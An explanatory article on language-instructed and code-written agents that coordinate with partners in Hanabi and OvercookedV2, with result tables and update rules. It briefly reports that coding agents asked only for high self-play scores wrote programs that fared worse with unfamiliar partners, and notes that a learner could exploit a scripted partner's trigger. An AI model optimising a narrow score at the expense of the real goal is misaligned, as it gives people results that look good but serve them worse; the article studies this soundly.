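Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, introduced InstructRL, a method that lets a person choose an agent's convention by describing it in a sentence or two. They first tried it on a small game in which Alice can see which of five balls are worth a point and which lose one, but Bob can't. She says a number, and he takes a ball or ends the game. Any code works if both of them know it, and ordinary Q-learning settled on codes that people would be unlikely to guess. When Bob's instruction was to select the same number as his partner, all ten training runs ended with the obvious code, in which he takes the ball she names and ends the game when she repeats a number.

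For Hanabi, one instruction told the agent to play cards when its partner named their colour, and another told it to do so when its partner named their number. For each possible last move by the partner and each possible reply, the team asked GPT-3.5 whether the agent should make that reply under the instruction. They stored the answers before training began. The answers became a probability p(a) for each action a, and the agent chose the action with the highest value of

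Q(τ, a) + λ log p(a)

where Q is the estimated long-run reward after the game so far, τ, and λ is the weight of the instruction. The probabilities came from a softmax that scored each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as 0, multiplied by a constant β. The logarithms for a "yes" and a "no" therefore differ by exactly β, so an approved action starts with an advantage of λβ. This decides between conventions that would earn about the same, but the agent can still override the instruction when another move is worth much more.

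The instructed agents scored between 23.8 and 23.9 with copies of themselves, almost the same as ordinary Q-learning agents. Ten people then played one game with each of three agents. A team that made three wrong plays scored 0.

| Agent | Average score | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 9.8 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed, but the person did not see the instruction | 7.8 | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed, and the person saw the instruction | 18.7 | 1 of 10 |

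Following a human convention helped only once the agent's partner knew which convention it was. Knowing the instruction mainly prevented lost games, since the teams scored about 19.6, 19.5 and 20.8 when those games are left out. The study did not test whether people would play better with the ordinary agent after reading a description of its habits. That agent used both kinds of hint to mean "play", so a short description might have helped there too.

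### Turning a rulebook into a program

Hanabi players have written down much more detailed conventions than these. The H-group, an online community, publishes a set that starts at Level 1 with the "chop", a player's oldest card without a hint, which they will normally discard next. A hint that includes the chop may be a warning to save it, while any other hint is a request to play.

Suppose the piles have reached red 3, yellow 4, green 3, blue 3 and purple 2, and your partner says "4" and points to a single card that is not your chop. The hint alone leaves five possible colours, but under the conventions the card must be playable now, so it must be red, green or blue.

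In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (November 2026), Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues gave these conventions to coding agents like the one that wrote the StarCraft programs. Each agent had two hours to write a program that would play well with partners written separately. It received the rules of the game and an evaluator that paired its program only with copies of itself. The agents could also devise their own tests, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 wrote alternative partners to try its programs with. Each finished program played without further help from the language model.

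The tests used three bots in place of human partners. One, the Will-Hanabi bot, was written by a community developer and follows the H-group's conventions. The other two were trained on more than 147,000 games between people. The table compares the programs with off-belief learning, one of the strongest earlier methods for playing with unfamiliar partners.

| Policy | With a copy of itself | With bots trained on human games | With the convention-following bot |
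|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 24.1 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra's programs, no conventions supplied | 19.7 | 17.0 | 12.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra's programs, conventions supplied | 21.5 | 17.9 | 20.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's programs, no conventions supplied | 20.6 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's programs, conventions supplied | 21.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Neural network guided by Astra's programs | 24.3 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

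Supplying the conventions helped greatly when the partner was the bot that follows them. It made no consistent difference with the bots trained on human games, perhaps because not everyone in those games played by the H-group's rules. Hu and Sadigh's participants also found that a written convention is useful only with partners who share it.

Programs written without the supplied text still did far better with the convention-following bot than off-belief learning did. The models had probably learned some of the conventions already. When Chirra and colleagues quizzed four models on Level 1, the models scored between 83 and 89 per cent.

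The conventions also enabled the programs to complete a "finesse", a move that needs at least three players. One player hints at a card that can't be played yet, and the next player has to infer that they hold the missing card and play it without a hint about it. Astra's programs completed 32 per cent of the available finesses with the conventions and none without them. Agents trained by ordinary self-play also completed none, and the Will-Hanabi bot completed 48 per cent.

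The programs' weakness was that they scored lower with copies of themselves than trained networks did. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write code that draws the right conclusions from a long series of moves, which a network can learn over billions of steps. They therefore combined the two by training a network through self-play with the loss

L = L_SP − λ · E[log π(a_code | τ)]

where L_SP is the ordinary self-play loss, a_code is the move the program would make after the game so far, and λ was 0.2. The second term rewards the network for giving that move a high probability. This works much like InstructRL, with a whole program in place of GPT-3.5's yes-or-no answers. The resulting network matched the best methods in self-play and scored higher than any of them with both kinds of bot. It even did slightly better with the Will-Hanabi bot than that bot does with itself (21.05).

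### Programs that work out a code with their partner

Chirra and colleagues also tested coding agents on OvercookedV2, the version of the game in which one player knows the recipe and the other has to find it out. They gave the agents no conventions for it. The scores below are for pairs of programs from separate runs of the same model. The second column shows the best of six earlier methods in each kitchen.

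| Kitchen | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded coordination, simple | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded coordination, ring | 83 | 150 | 130 |
| Protocol formation, simple | 7 | 155 | 172 |
| Protocol formation, wide | 23 | 177 | 218 |
| Demo cook, simple | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo cook, wide | 62 | 211 | 203 |

Programs from different models also worked well together, perhaps partly because the models learned from similar text and so make similar assumptions, though people also rely on shared assumptions when they work with strangers. Memory of the benchmark is a less likely explanation, because Astra could not name any of the six kitchens and its programs also did well in two kitchens the researchers had just designed. In one of these, ordinary self-play agents scored 90 with copies of themselves and 31 with strangers, while Astra's programs scored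 74 with copies and 66 with strangers.

The wording of the coding agents' own instructions mattered too. When Chirra and colleagues asked only for the highest self-play score, the stronger models wrote programs that did better with copies of themselves but lost more when paired with unfamiliar partners.

The protocol formation kitchens are the most revealing, because the players must develop their signals during the game. In one of Astra's programs, the player who knows the recipe places markers on counters and watches which ingredient the cook puts in the pot. It keeps a weight w for each way in which the cook might be reading the markers. Whenever the cook starts a dish, the program updates the weights by

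new w ∝ (0.85 w + 0.15 w₀) × likelihood

where w₀ is the starting weight. The likelihood is 0.98 if that reading predicted the cook's choice and 0.02 if it predicted the other ingredient.

Suppose there are only two readings, A and B, which start equally likely. If the cook's first choice fits A, the weight of A rises to 98 per cent. If the next choice fits B, the weight of B rises to 83 per cent. Without the 0.15 term, both would be at 50 per cent. The program therefore counts recent behaviour more heavily, which suits a partner who may change their mind.

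One of Fable's programs lets both players adjust to each other. The player who knows the recipe switches to a different signal if the cook leaves the pot empty for 20 steps or starts the wrong dish. If the markers change while food is already in the pot, and the new pattern persists, the cook treats the change as a correction and revises its reading of the markers.

A coding agent wrote these programs in full before the game began, but what a signal means in a particular game depends on both players. A policy written in advance is therefore not necessarily rigid. In practice, the learned networks that serve as partners in fictitious co-play are more rigid than these programs.

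Such a program could also serve as a training partner, giving a learner practice with a partner that revises its signals. Chirra and colleagues did not try this, and the learner could still exploit the script. It might discover, for example, that leaving the pot empty for exactly 20 steps makes its partner change signals. The program is also limited to the explanations its author listed. One of Fable's cooks weighs 17 explanations of its partner's behaviour, and a person could easily signal in a way that none of them covers. Chirra and colleagues warn against treating their results with bots as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people.

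### When the text is unclear

A written instruction or convention stays the same however badly the learner misunderstands it. The four models that Chirra and colleagues tested recalled most of the Hanabi conventions but solved only 42 to 75 per cent of worked examples that applied them. Conventions could also lower weaker models' scores. Programs written by GPT-5.6 Luna, a less capable model, averaged 13.8 points when playing with copies of themselves if the model had been given no conventions, and 1.5 if it had. A human teacher would have noticed the confusion after a game or two and suggested something simpler.

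According to Siu and colleagues, Hanabi players commonly agree on conventions before a game and review their play afterwards. A coding agent that reads the H-group's rules has the equivalent of that agreement but not of the review. It can see from test games that its score is low, but nobody tells it which hint it misread.

Changing an instruction after training can also be hard. Hu and Sadigh added GPT-3.5's advice to Q-learning agents that had already been trained. The agents' scores with copies of themselves fell, and they coordinated hardly any better with agents that had trained under the same instruction. A person who wanted a different convention would have to wait for a new training run. Hu and Sadigh suggest that people might one day specify what they want through dialogue with the agent. The agent could then ask what an instruction means, but someone would have to be there to answer.
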